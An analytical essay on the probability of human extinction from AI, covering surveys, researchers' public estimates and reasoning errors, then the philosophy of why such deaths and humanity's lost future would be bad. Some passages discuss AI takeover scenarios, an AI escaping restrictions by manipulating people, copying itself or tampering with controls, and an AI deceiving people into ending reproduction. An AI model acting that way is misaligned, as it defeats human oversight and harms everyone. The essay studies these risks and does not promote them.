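Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could lead to this outcome, so the outcome can't be more likely to happen that way than through AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who answered the narrower question gave a median of 10 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the broader one. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the two groups' answers are inconsistent. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the 2022 survey produced the same medians. Naming a specific danger may have made it easier to imagine.

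The means are far above the medians because a minority of AI researchers gave very high numbers. It is therefore defensible to summarise the same answers as a risk of 5 per cent, using the median, or 16 per cent, using the mean.

A smaller survey from February 2026 covered 59 people at a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 per cent, and the mean was 34 per cent. The answers ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. The question did not mention AI, so it also covered nuclear war and pandemics. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and worried mostly about indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation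 had collapsed.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) estimated the probability of human extinction from AI between 2023 and 2100. Their answers ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37 per cent at the 95th, even leaving out seven people who answered zero. Superforecasters usually give figures below 1 per cent. They have badly underestimated how fast AI would progress, which is a reason to trust them less on whether and when people will build dangerous systems, but weaker evidence that they are wrong about what such systems would do.

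### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the AI researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, replied that Coxon was right and that his own estimate was ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Their colleague Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within a few years. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) printed all three posts. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the risk from current models is low.

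Coxon's post soon had over 110 million views. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* describes two common reactions to Hubinger's reply. Some people thought it was a terrible blunder, and others thought it was a way to market Anthropic through fear, weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reported that AI researchers backed the warning and that the Pentagon rejected it.

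A commercial motive would be a good reason to discount what a company's staff say. It does less to explain the views of Coxon, who had just quit, or Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 and has put the chance of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent. But the number may still be wrong, because sincere people make mistakes and people who work together tend to make the same ones.

Hubinger's figure is unusual in naming both extinction and a deadline. It is also very high. If all the risk came from takeovers, and a takeover had Greenblatt's 25 per cent chance of killing everyone, Hubinger would need to put the chance of a takeover within ten years at 40 per cent or more. He would need to go higher still because Greenblatt allows 300 years for people to die, while Hubinger allows only what remains of the ten years after the takeover. So Hubinger either expects takeovers to be much deadlier than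 Greenblatt does, includes deaths from human misuse and accidents, or thinks a takeover is more likely than not.

### What most of the figures combine

Few of the other published figures are for extinction alone. The estimates from Carlsmith, Dung, Adelstein and both surveys also include permanent disempowerment. Many p(doom) figures, which are people's estimates of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe, are broader too. Axios points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the probability of things going "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, but that phrase need not mean extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts p(doom) at 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear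 holocaust.

In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, a post about Marks's phrase, Benthall (2026) asks what could be as bad as extinction. Permanent oppression under an AI is one candidate, but the question is fair because nobody can check a forecast that includes unnamed outcomes or compare it with other forecasts.

Two people can give the same survey answer and still have very different probabilities of extinction. Suppose both give the median answer from the February survey, 25 per cent, and all of it comes from AI takeovers. One thinks a takeover would kill everyone a quarter of the time, so their probability of extinction is about 6 per cent. The other agrees with the pessimist in the table, so theirs is 22.5 per cent. A newspaper that reported either person as giving "a one in four chance that AI kills us all" would overstate their estimate, in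 the first case by a factor of four.

### Where the arithmetic goes wrong

The hardest part of combining the estimates is accounting for how the steps depend on each other. Adelstein gives a 30 per cent chance that ordinary training fails to align an AI, and a 30 per cent chance that better methods also fail, given that ordinary training has failed. But if ordinary training has failed, alignment is harder than he expected, which should make the better methods more likely to fail as well. Raising the second figure to 60 per cent for this reason would double the final probability to 5.2 per cent. Adelstein may have allowed for this already, but it is hard to tell from a single number.

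Dividing an event into many steps can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps at 90 per cent each multiply to 35 per cent, and ten at 80 per cent to 11 per cent. The number of steps shouldn't matter in principle. If an event has a 50 per cent chance and someone divides it into five equally likely steps, each should get 87 per cent. But if they are reluctant to give such high numbers and write 70 per cent instead, the estimate for the event falls to 17 per cent. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One critic of Carlsmith's report similarly objected that giving a catastrophe a 5 per cent chance means being 95 per cent confident that it won't happen, which is a lot of confidence to have about a new technology over fifty years.

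Carlsmith tried to check for this by rewriting his argument with three premises, which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. He again got about 5 per cent. He admits this is a weak test, since he was already used to his original numbers. Good forecasters often break a question into steps anyway, because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events.

Listing many ways for a disaster to happen can make the estimate too high, just as splitting one route into a long chain of required steps can make it too low. Five independent routes with a 10 per cent chance each give a 41 per cent chance of at least one, and people can always think of more routes to add. Forecasters should check their estimates for both errors.

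A chain of premises covers only the route it describes. Carlsmith says his estimate is a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, because these could happen without all his premises being true. He would add a percentage point or two for that. Other routes can add far more to the total. Adelstein gives about an 8 per cent chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, or that AI will lead to either in some other way. That is three times his figure for misaligned AI, and the two together add up to between 10 and 11 per cent.

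The warnings of September 2026 are easy to double count, as Anthropic's four break-ins are, because Coxon, Hubinger and Marks all worked at the same company and had seen much of the same evidence. A reader who started at 5 per cent and doubled the odds once for each of them would arrive at about 30 per cent. If the second and third posts added nothing, the right answer would be a little under 10 per cent. The right answer is probably somewhere in between, since the later posts at least show that Coxon was not alone in his view.

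Even careful writing can mix up time spans. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) correctly quotes Hubinger's estimate as a chance "within the next decade", but later restates it as a chance "by 2030". If the risk were the same every year, a 10 per cent chance over ten years would mean only about 4.4 per cent by the end of 2030, and a 10 per cent chance by the end of 2030 would mean about 22 per cent over ten years. The risk is unlikely to be constant, but no plausible pattern makes the two statements equivalent.

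The same problem can be easy to miss when someone multiplies two estimates. Multiplying a 35 per cent chance of a takeover within ten years by Greenblatt's 25 per cent gives about 9 per cent, but this is not the chance that humanity is extinct in ten years, because Greenblatt's figure covers the 300 years after a takeover.

Finally, the people who publish estimates were often already worried. Carlsmith says this is true of himself and most of the people he discusses the subject with, and the organisers of the February summit say it is true of their survey respondents. A critic of the survey added that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, and had then recommended essays by leading members of the same group.

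This kind of selection can have a big effect even if everyone is honest. Imagine 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 put the risk at 1 per cent and 100 put it at 30 per cent. Their average is about 4 per cent. If one in twenty of the unworried and half of the worried go to work on AI safety, a survey of that field would give an average of about 16 per cent, four times as high, even though nobody had learned anything new. The survey would not show which group is right, though. The worried researchers may have looked at the evidence more carefully and entered the field because of what they found. Surveys of AI researchers in general have the opposite weakness, because most respondents have spent little time on the question. These surveys may also be skewed by who chooses to respond, since only 15 per cent of the people Grace and colleagues contacted took part.

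### Do the numbers mean anything?

Several writers responded to Hubinger by objecting to giving any number at all. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that a probability from a senior researcher sounds like an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Epidemiologists, by contrast, could compare COVID with earlier outbreaks. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and that researchers should warn people about them, but thinks they can do so without made-up numbers. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the idea of inventing a number because the real question has too many parts to keep in one's head. Hinton partly agrees, saying that anyone who gives such probabilities, apparently including himself, is making a wild guess.

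Some experimental evidence supports the critics. Grace and colleagues describe a related study in which college graduates estimated existential risk from AI. Their answers differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were far lower when the question included examples of the odds of other rare events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might give steadier answers, but wording also had large effects in the survey of AI authors. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines would be able to do every occupation. The forecasts were about 70 years apart, although the two questions are nearly the same.

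Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND had similar doubts, so instead of estimating a probability, they listed what an AI would need to kill everyone. A government can act on such a list, for example by watching for certain industrial gases, without first deciding whether the risk is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, raise the deeper doubt that science may have no way to settle the question. They consider the claim that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI pursued it to the extreme, and ask what a mathematical model would need to test the argument for that claim. They compare this to testing an argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. A model in which the Moon stands still cannot test that argument, however precise it is in other ways.

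A useful model of extinction risk has to meet several conditions. It can't just give the AI one button marked "help" and another marked "harm", because much of the worry is that human values are hard to define. The AI must be able to take apart nearly anything in its surroundings, and some outcomes must represent human extinction. The AI also needs at least one way around the restrictions people place on it, such as manipulating others, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions, or using an effect its designers didn't know about.

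Each condition makes the model harder to analyse, and a model that meets them all may be too complicated to prove much about. Researchers could run experiments instead, but informative ones might require building the AI that could be dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to establish whether the danger is real.

This is a good argument against expecting a proof. It is a weaker argument against rough estimates of the separate terms, and Kovarik and colleagues themselves suggest dividing the problem into parts that simpler models could handle. For instance, we can already learn something about P(S|A) from tests of how well AI breaks into networks, even though they leave out most of what a takeover would involve. P(E|S) is much harder to estimate, because nobody can run an experiment on what an AI would do after conquering the world.

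The main reply to these doubts is that people have to act on some view of the risk, whether or not they state it. A homeowner who declines to insure a £300,000 house against fire for £300 a year, when they could easily afford it, is acting as if the chance of losing the house in a given year were below about one in a thousand. Carlsmith makes the same point about the future in general, saying that people's actions often amount to bets even if they never make a forecast. He also prefers a rough number to a phrase like "significant risk", because others can then see where they disagree with him.

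The mathematician Timothy Gowers faced a choice of this kind. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he did not know how worried to be, and the stakes were high enough to make it worth finding out. The institute's founder, Jacob Tsimerman, thinks mathematicians should help even if they can lower the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, which would save over eight million lives on average. This reasoning works without knowing the total risk, but it requires a guess about how much difference mathematicians could make, and Gold could fairly ask where the tenth of a point comes from.

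Distrusting the numbers also doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Adelstein gives the example of someone who starts with an estimate of 1 per cent and then admits some doubt. They now think there is a 90 per cent chance that 1 per cent is right, an 8 per cent chance that the true figure is zero, and a 2 per cent chance that it is 30 per cent. Their overall estimate rises to 1.5 per cent, because a low estimate can be too low by much more than it can be too high.

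The critics' case is strongest against a single number given without explanation. Someone who puts the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at one in a million might believe that nobody will build capable enough AI by then, that it would not attack, that it would lose, or that it would leave survivors. Evidence that refuted one of these beliefs would not refute the others, so listeners can't tell which evidence matters until the speaker gives a separate probability for each step.

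Many decisions don't need an exact figure. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the risk of extinction is above 1 per cent, then the middle forecaster (2.25 per cent) and the pessimist (57.6 per cent) should both support it, and only the sceptic would refuse. Forecasts can't determine that threshold, because it depends on how burdensome the precaution is and how bad human extinction would be.

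## Valuing the deaths of everyone alive

Nearly everyone agrees that it would be very bad if an AI killed every human, but people disagree about why. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, sorts their reasons by distinguishing Going Extinct, the process by which humanity ends, from Being Extinct, the state of there being no humans afterwards. The distinction is like the one between dying and being dead. Someone can dread a painful death without minding no longer existing, or can mind both.

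Torres imagines a superintelligence that kills everyone on Earth over the course of a week, by means that nobody understands. Torres doubts that this will happen and asks only how bad it would be. The most obvious harm is that billions of people would suffer and die early. The "consensus view" is that human extinction would be bad at least insofar as it causes suffering or involuntary early death.

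Three kinds of view are compatible with this, and they differ about Being Extinct. On an equivalence view, Being Extinct is neither good nor bad, so extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and deaths involved in Going Extinct. On a further-loss view, Being Extinct is also bad, because of what humanity's end would destroy or prevent. On a pro-extinctionist view, Being Extinct would be better than continuing to exist, although most people who hold such views think killing everyone would be a terrible way to bring it about.

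Some philosophers define "humanity" broadly enough to include any descendants of comparable moral status, even artificial ones. If an AI of that kind killed every member of *Homo sapiens* and survived, these philosophers might deny that humanity had gone extinct. But the same people would have died, so the consensus view applies under either definition.

### Where the three views part

Torres plots the badness of a catastrophe against the number of deaths. If every death counts equally, the badness rises in a straight line as more people die, and nearly everyone in all three families accepts this part of the graph. They disagree about what happens when deaths reach 100 per cent. The line levels off on an equivalence view, drops on a pro-extinctionist view, and jumps on a further-loss view. Derek Parfit thought the jump was enormous.

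Let N be the number of people alive, and let each death count as one unit of badness. A catastrophe that kills n people, where n is less than N, has a badness of n. If it kills everyone, its badness is

- N on an equivalence view
- N + L on a further-loss view, where L is the value of what is lost besides the lives of those killed
- N − G on a pro-extinctionist view, where G is whatever is gained by there being no more humans.

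Arguments about future generations mostly concern L. Someone who thinks L is zero still has to account for the deaths of all N people alive today, about 8.2 billion.

On an equivalence view, extinction is the worst catastrophe only because it kills the most people. If an attack has already killed 99.99 per cent of humanity, killing the rest makes it only very slightly worse. An equivalence theorist should therefore care about the expected number of deaths and hardly at all about whether anyone survives. On Greenblatt's figures, about 2.05 billion of the 4.2 billion expected deaths from a takeover come from the chance that everyone dies, and the rest, slightly more than half, come from outcomes in which humanity survives.

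The size of N is hard to feel. Torres points out that a fourth victim in a murder spree feels like a much bigger addition than one more death in a war that has killed nearly two million people. Breaking a large number into smaller parts can help. Reading out the names of everyone now alive, at one name a second without a break, would take about 260 years.

### Why death is bad for the person who dies

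Most of N's badness depends on death being bad for the people who die. According to the deprivation account, a death is bad for someone to the extent that it makes their life as a whole worse than it would otherwise have been. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have had 25 good years followed by 5 years of suffering. If a good year is worth 8 and a bad year is worth −4, her death costs her

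25 × 8 − 5 × 4 = 180

If she would instead have had 25 bad years and then 5 good ones, the sum is −100 + 40 = −60, and dying at 25 is better for her than living on. So on this account, not every death is bad, and some deaths are worse than others, since a child usually has more to lose than a ninety-year-old.

Everyone alive would eventually die, so an AI that killed them all would take only the years they had left. If 8.2 billion people had an average of 40 years left, the total loss would be 328 billion years of life. Some of those years would have been miserable, but the deaths would still be bad overall unless the years would have contained at least as much bad as good across the whole world.

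### The Epicurean objection

The Greek philosopher Epicurus thought that "death is nothing to us", meaning that it is not bad for the person who dies. He held that only experiences can be good or bad for us in themselves, and that death is not an experience. Death also cannot cause a dead person to have any experiences, because that person no longer exists.

The Epicurean argument applies better to being dead than to dying, because dying can hurt. An Epicurean can agree that a week of slaughter would be very bad because of the pain and terror. But a sufficiently capable AI might kill everyone instantly and without warning. Torres notes that whether an equivalence theorist would consider this bad may depend on whether Epicurus was right. If he was, and extinction is bad only because of what people experience, then killing everyone this way would not be bad.

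The philosopher Thomas Nagel found a gap in arguments of this kind. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because of the pain it prevents, whether or not it leads to any pleasure later. It would be bad for someone if it made them sleep through a wedding they had looked forward to. An event can therefore be good or bad for us because of the experiences it stops us from having, and death stops all of them. Wareham argues in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* that this reply succeeds even if pleasure and pain are the only things that matter.

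Epicureans can still ask *when* death harms its victim, since before death the person is still alive, and afterwards nobody is left to be harmed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several answers. Some philosophers think death harms people while they are alive, by thwarting desires they already have, and others think it harms them during the years they would have enjoyed. The simplest answer is that the harm doesn't happen at any particular time. If Hilda's life contains 200 units of good, and would have contained 380 had she lived longer, then her life is worse by 180, and this comparison between whole lives doesn't depend on a date.

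Lucretius, a Roman follower of Epicurus, added that nobody minds not having existed before they were born, so nobody should mind not existing after they die. But people who object to death usually object to losing the rest of a good life, and they lost nothing like that by not existing before they were born.

A harder problem is that missing out on something is not always a harm. Most people would have better lives if they were geniuses, yet not being geniuses doesn't seem to harm them. Philosophers have suggested several ways to separate such cases from death. One is to count a missed good as a harm only if the person had a realistic chance of having it. The deaths in an AI attack would easily meet this condition, because the victims wouldn't have needed extraordinary luck to live another year.

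The Epicurean view also implies that someone who kills a happy twenty-year-old in her sleep with a painless poison does her no harm. Most people would rather reject a premise of the argument than accept this. According to *Death's Distinctive Harm*, philosophers now largely agree that death harms people by depriving them of goods, though they still disagree about when the harm occurs and who suffers it.

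### Duties to people, but not to create them

Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) is the best-known early defence of an equivalence view. Critics had argued that because utilitarians want people to be happy, they must want as many happy people as possible. Narveson replied that utilitarianism requires making everyone who exists as happy as possible, which doesn't require creating more people.

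Narveson gives the example of a country called Fervia, whose king promises to increase the general happiness by annexing a city of extremely happy Martians. Suppose there are a million Fervians with an average happiness of 1, and a million Martians with an average of 2. After the annexation, the average is 1.5, but no Fervian is better off. He thinks that parents who have a happy child to make the world happier are making the same mistake. The child isn't happier than before, because there was no child before, and nobody else is happier either unless the child benefits them.

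Someone who accepts Narveson's argument that a child cannot be better off for having been born, because there is nothing to compare its life with, can still hold that people are worse off for having been killed. A person killed at 25 has a shorter life than they would otherwise have had, so we can compare two possible lives of the same person. If someone is never born, the only life to consider is the one they would have had, and there is no other life of theirs to compare it with.

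Narveson compares creating people with making promises. We have a duty to keep our promises, but no duty to make as many promises as we can so that we can keep them. Similarly, duties towards people arise only if there are people. He thinks it is wrong to have a child who would be miserable, because there would then be an actual person whose suffering the parents could have prevented. But if a couple doesn't have a child who would have been happy, there is nobody they have failed. He concludes that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than an empty one, and that preferring the one with people is a matter of taste.

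Narveson no longer relies on utilitarianism for his view of procreation. In his later article *Population and Having Children Now*, he denies that we have any general obligation to promote happiness. He thinks people should have as many children as they want and can look after, provided the children have decent prospects and nobody else is injured.

Someone can also reach a similar conclusion while accepting that a person who would have had a good life loses something by never being born. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (Roberts 2025) grants this loss but defends the view that a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. On this view, the loss to someone hit by a car counts in full, but the loss to a child who is never conceived doesn't count. The people an AI killed would be like the car's victim, because they would have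 existed and the attack would have left them worse off.

The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Roberts is answering, thinks extinction is the worst of all practically possible outcomes, partly because of the people who would never live. He and Roberts could still agree about how bad it would be for an AI to kill 8.2 billion people, because McMahan counts the loss of those future lives in addition to the badness of the deaths.

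### Finneron-Burns's four reasons

Narveson's argument is mainly about what makes outcomes good or bad. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, asks what could make causing or allowing extinction *wrong*. She considers four reasons:

1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would disappear.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
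4. They would also go through several kinds of psychological trauma.

She judges them by contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory. Roughly, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. The reason for rejecting the principle has to be what it would mean for some individual, so it isn't enough that the world would contain less of something valuable.

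Finneron-Burns concludes that only the third and fourth reasons count. The first fails because someone who is never born has no life that the principle could make worse, and so has no complaint. The second fails because no individual has a complaint about the disappearance of civilisation in itself. It could still matter indirectly, if living people were distressed to learn that everything they had worked on would vanish, but this distress would fall under the fourth reason. The third and fourth reasons count because pain, early death and trauma happen to particular people, who could reasonably reject a principle that permitted an AI, or anyone else, to inflict them.

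In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) object to her treatment of the first reason. They think nothing inherent in her moral theory rules out possible people having a claim to be brought into existence. If they are right, causing extinction is wrong for the first reason as well as the two she accepts.

Contractualism has more trouble explaining why killing everyone is so much worse than killing one person. In Scanlon's version, we compare individuals' objections one at a time, and no victim has a stronger objection than a single murdered person would have. This easily explains why the attack would be wrong, but premise 5 is about how bad the outcome would be, which also seems to depend on the total number of deaths.

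### The trauma of knowing that everyone will die

Finneron-Burns's fourth reason may be more important than it looks. Torres argues that Going Extinct could cause suffering that other disasters don't. In a war or an epidemic, people can find comfort in knowing that their children, their country or at least the rest of the world will survive them. Nobody could honestly offer that comfort to people who knew that everybody was about to die. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would also stop caring about much of what gives our lives value, because we do so much on the assumption that others will carry it on.

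How much this suffering adds depends on how the AI attacks. It would add nothing if everyone died at the same moment without warning. A takeover that left people alive for decades, under an AI they expected to kill them eventually, could cause a great deal of it before anyone died.

It also means that more than the number of deaths may change as the share of people killed approaches 100 per cent. *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics* (Torres 2025) treats catastrophes that cause extinction as different in kind from those that don't. An equivalence theorist could accept this in a limited sense, because this kind of despair depends on people believing that no one will survive. But the despair would be part of Going Extinct and would end when the last person died.

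### Being killed and dying out

An AI could also end humanity without killing anyone. Torres describes a superintelligence that convinces everyone that having children is wrong. People stop having them, and over the next 120 years the species disappears. If the arguments were good and nobody was coerced, an equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, but a further-loss theorist would still consider the extinction a tragedy.

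Unlike dying out in this way, an attack deprives people of years they would otherwise have had, and does so against their will. Both differences matter on almost any view. Even David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if there were no more people, considers extinction morally acceptable only if people die out rather than being killed.

Consent also matters in cases between these two. If an AI secretly made everyone infertile, nobody would die earlier, but people who wanted children would lose the chance to have them. An equivalence theorist can object on behalf of those people, without mentioning the children they didn't have. The same goes for an AI that persuaded people with lies, because a choice based on deception is not fully voluntary. Even an honest and peaceful ending might be hard on the last generation, who would grow old with nobody younger to run hospitals or produce food.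 An equivalence theorist would also count that suffering, unless machines or careful planning prevented it.

It is less clear whether being killed deliberately is worse for the victims than being killed by accident. Hilda would lose the same years whether an asteroid or an AI killed her at 25. An attack may add fear and humiliation, but the main difference is that someone may have wronged her. Premise 5 requires only that her death is bad, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone wronged her.

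### Who would be to blame

An AI could attack deliberately without being a moral agent. A moral agent can understand moral reasons and act on them, and so can deserve blame. A bear that kills a hiker does nothing wrong, though the death is as bad for the hiker as being murdered. If an AI that killed everyone were not a moral agent either, it would have wronged nobody, but the extinction would still be very bad.

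*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow as the philosophers most closely associated with the idea of a responsibility gap. They think that if a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, it may be unjustified to hold anyone responsible, because the car acted autonomously. The chapter itself argues that autonomous AI doesn't create such a gap.

The case for a responsibility gap is strongest when nobody could have controlled the system or foreseen the harm. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* observes that the best AI systems tend to be the least controllable and the least transparent. But developers can foresee a danger without being able to predict exactly how it will happen. Someone who lets a tiger loose in a crowded square is responsible for the injuries even if they couldn't have predicted whom it would bite. After public warnings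 like Hubinger's in September 2026, an AI company would struggle to argue that the deaths were unforeseeable. Governments that knew of the risk and allowed it might share the blame, and so might investors who funded the AI's development.

If the AI were a moral agent, it could also be to blame, but this wouldn't excuse the people who built it. A general who arms a militia that has committed massacres is partly responsible for its next massacre, even though the fighters are responsible too.

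Courts normally assign responsibility so that they can punish someone, compensate victims or discourage others. After extinction there would be no courts and no victims to compensate, so responsibility for extinction can influence what people do only if they take it seriously beforehand.

### Putting a price on it

Governments put a monetary value on preventing deaths to decide how much to spend on things like safer roads. They use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a figure of $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012.

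The $14.2 million figure is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not on what anyone would accept in exchange for their life. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average the change would prevent one death. If a new guardrail is likely to save three lives, the department values that benefit at $42.6 million and can compare it with the rail's cost.

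Multiplying the figure by the world's population gives

8.2 billion × $14.2 million ≈ $116,000 trillion

or very roughly a thousand years of the world's current economic output. This conveys that the loss would be huge, but it would be a mistake to treat the number as a measurement.

One problem is that people value small risks and certain death very differently. Someone who would pay $142 to avoid a one in 100,000 risk of death couldn't afford to pay 100,000 times as much to avoid certain death. The same person might refuse to be killed for any sum. The method works for small risks because people can afford to pay to avoid them and will accept money to take them.

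The American figure also reflects what Americans can afford. Analysts who used lower figures for poorer countries would count poor people's deaths as less bad only because those people can pay less. Even within one country, officials disagree about whose lives should count for more. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at double the adult rate, and withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*. The Federal Register notice (2026) cites W. Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt Law School, who saw "no sound rationale" for the approach. The deprivation account offers a possible rationale, since children have more years to lose, though it doesn't imply that they lose exactly twice as much.

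The most basic problem is that the method assumes the rest of society will carry on. When people say what they would pay for a safer car, they imagine that their families will survive them and that money will still buy things, but neither would be true if everyone died.

The method is more reliable for small changes in the risk of extinction. A precaution that reduced the risk by one in a million would prevent 8,200 deaths on average, which at the American rate is worth about $116 billion. If the US government counted only its own population of about 340 million, the benefit would still be about $4.8 billion. But this calculation treats a one in a million chance of killing everyone as no worse than the certain deaths of 8,200 people in scattered accidents. After the accidents, relatives would mourn, neighbours would help, and the victims' children would grow up. An equivalence theorist might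 think the extinction risk somewhat worse because of the despair it could cause, and a further-loss theorist would think it much worse.

None of these ways of valuing the deaths counts people who have not yet been born. Someone who cared nothing about future generations could accept premise 5 because an AI would kill billions of people who wanted to go on living. For this reason, Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, supports doing a great deal to prevent extinction.

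## Valuing what would be lost if humanity ended

Billions of people will die whether or not an AI ever attacks. If humanity lasts another thousand years, many more people will die than are alive now, some young and some in great pain. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, uses this to help explain why many people think extinction would be terrible for some reason besides the deaths. When people die in the ordinary way, others outlive them, which would not be true in an extinction.

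An equivalence theorist can answer that an attack, unlike ordinary mortality, would take decades of life from nearly everyone at once. But that explains N, the badness of the deaths, not L, the value of whatever else would be lost. Philosophers who believe in L disagree about how big it is and what it consists of.

### Parfit's comparison

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, compares three outcomes, each worse than the one before: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think that the greater difference in badness is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

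If only deaths count, most people are right. The smaller war would kill about 8.1 billion of the 8.2 billion people alive, and extinction would kill the other 82 million. The step from peace to the smaller war is therefore 99 times as bad as the step from that war to extinction.

Parfit disagreed because of how much time humanity may have left. He expected Earth to stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If civilisation is 5,000 years old and we shrink its whole possible history to a single day, everything so far has taken less than half a second. The survivors of the smaller war and their descendants could still have almost all of that history ahead of them.

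Parfit thought two very different groups would agree with him about how bad human extinction would be. Classical utilitarians would regret the loss of the happiness that future people would have had. The other group cares little about the sum of happiness but a great deal about science, the arts and progress towards a just world, and would expect the greatest achievements in these to come later. Parfit had particular hopes for ethics without religion, which he said many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

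The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick had made a similar judgement a century earlier. In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick (1907) described a universal refusal to have children as "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Torres notes that Sidgwick had no such objection to individuals who stayed celibate. Parfit cites Sidgwick as condemning the destruction of mankind, but Sidgwick's original example isolates L better because nobody in it dies early.

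Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of a war that killed 99 per cent of people would recover. Let N be the loss if everyone now alive died, L the loss of humanity's future, and p the probability that the survivors recover and have the future humanity would otherwise have had. The expected loss in going from peace to that war is then 0.99N + (1 − p)L, and the further expected loss in going from that war to extinction is 0.01N + pL. If L is far bigger than N, the second loss is bigger as long as p is above a half. But at p = 0.9 it is only about nine times as big, and it can be thousands of times as big only if recovery is almost certain.

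After a war, a high p seems reasonable, since 82 million survivors are far more than the few thousand that Vermeer thinks humanity needs. After an AI takeover, p may be close to zero, because the survivors can't take back control. Much of L could then be gone while people are still alive.

### Counting future lives

On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more welfare in total, counting everyone who ever lives. A good life a million years from now counts for as much as a good life today. An extra good life makes the world better even if nobody else benefits from it.

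*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes an estimate by Nick Bostrom that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of normal length. Bostrom calls this conservative. At ten billion lives per century, humanity would reach that total in a million centuries, a tenth of the time Parfit thought Earth would stay habitable.

Suppose each future life would contain as much good as the average person alive today would lose by being killed. Then

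L / N = 10^16 / (8.2 × 10^9) ≈ 1.2 million

and the deaths of everyone alive are less than a millionth of what extinction would cost. Lowering the risk by one in a million would save not only 8,200 present people on average but also

10^16 × 10^−6 = 10^10

or ten billion future lives. This is why some people who hold the total view think that even tiny reductions in the risk of extinction are extremely valuable.

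Torres reports much larger estimates, up to 10^58 people in the universe, if humans spread through space and create digital people in vast computer simulations. The choice of estimate affects how bad an AI takeover would be if humans survived it. If an AI let humans keep Earth and live well there, humanity could still have Bostrom's 10^16 lives, so little would be lost by his estimate. By the larger estimate, nearly everything would be lost, unless the AIs that used the rest of the universe had valuable lives of their own.

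### Is it good to create happy people?

The large-number argument works only if creating a happy person makes the world better. Narveson denies this, and many people share his intuition. Clifton, in *Does the value of rational activity explain the badness of human extinction?*, sums up the objection with the slogan that we have reason to make people happy, but not to make happy people. If that is right, L includes nothing for the 10^16 people who would never be born, however good their lives would have been.

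One reply is that hardly anyone thinks it would be fine to create a billion people who would suffer terribly from birth to death. If the misery of possible people counts against creating them, their happiness should presumably count in favour. Narveson answers that nobody exists to complain of not being born, but this will convince only someone who already thinks that something can be bad only if there is a person who can complain of it.

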